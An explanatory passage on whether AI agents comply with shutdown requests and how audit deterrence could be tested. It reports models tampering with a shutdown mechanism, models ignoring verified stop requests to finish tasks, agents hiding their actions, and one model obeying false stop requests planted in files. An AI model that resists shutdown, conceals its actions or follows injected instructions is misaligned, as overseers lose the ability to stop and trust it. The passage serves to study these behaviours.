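In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organization that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. Critics objected that the models had received conflicting instructions, to complete the work and to allow the shutdown, and might have misjudged which took priority. On that view, the models were trying to obey and had no particular wish to survive. The programming experiment makes this criticism more plausible, because the cheating there stopped once the instructions had a clear order of priority.

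Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) developed a less ambiguous test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and let a model respond. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from an authorised operator. They tested seven models in 63,000 trials, using two sets of benchmark tasks and real conversations with software developers.

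Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on the first benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the second and 1.4 per cent in the developers' conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent, on the second benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any setting.

Without the signature check, Qwen's non-compliance on the second benchmark rose to 47.5 per cent, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. Ignoring an unverified request may be sensible caution. When Biyani and colleagues hid false stop requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none.

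In the developers' conversations, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about who sent it does not explain all of them. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work. Others misread the request. For example, when a message told Kimi K3 to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its computing budget, the model decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

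ShutdownMod measures whether a model stops when asked, with no penalty for refusing. It cannot detect a model that prevents people from making the request. Low refusal rates are encouraging for anyone who wants to switch off an ordinary agent, but they are weak evidence about an AI with a hidden goal of its own.

### Separating the explanations

When a warning about an audit makes a model behave better, the model may be weighing the risk of punishment, taking the warning as a hint about what its operator wants, or suspecting a test. Only the first is deterrence by punishment. The distinction matters because a hint works only on a model that tries to please its operator, and a model may no longer suspect a test in real use.

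An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by independently varying the chance of an audit, its consequences and the realism of the setting. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

| Change | Weighing costs | Following a hint | Suspecting a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-certain audit with no consequences | No improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| A heavier penalty with the same chance of an audit | More improvement | Little change | Little change |
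| The same warning in a more realistic setting | Same improvement | Same improvement | Less improvement |

The penalty would have to take away something the model was demonstrably working for, such as points towards completing its task. A 10 per cent chance of losing 50 points and a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 both have an expected loss of 5, so a model that weighed only expected losses would treat them alike. The researchers would also need a comparison group that received a plain instruction not to misbehave. Reliably detecting a fall in the rate of misbehaviour from 50 to 40 per cent would take about 385 runs in each group, far more than most of these studies used.

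A stronger version would not mention audits in the prompt. Agents with a memory would perform a long series of tasks, and the researchers would audit some groups often and others rarely, taking points from any agent they caught misbehaving. If the heavily audited agents learned to behave better, no hint in the prompt could explain it. The researchers would also have to leave the agents some way to hide what they had done, and check whether they used it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to hide their actions.
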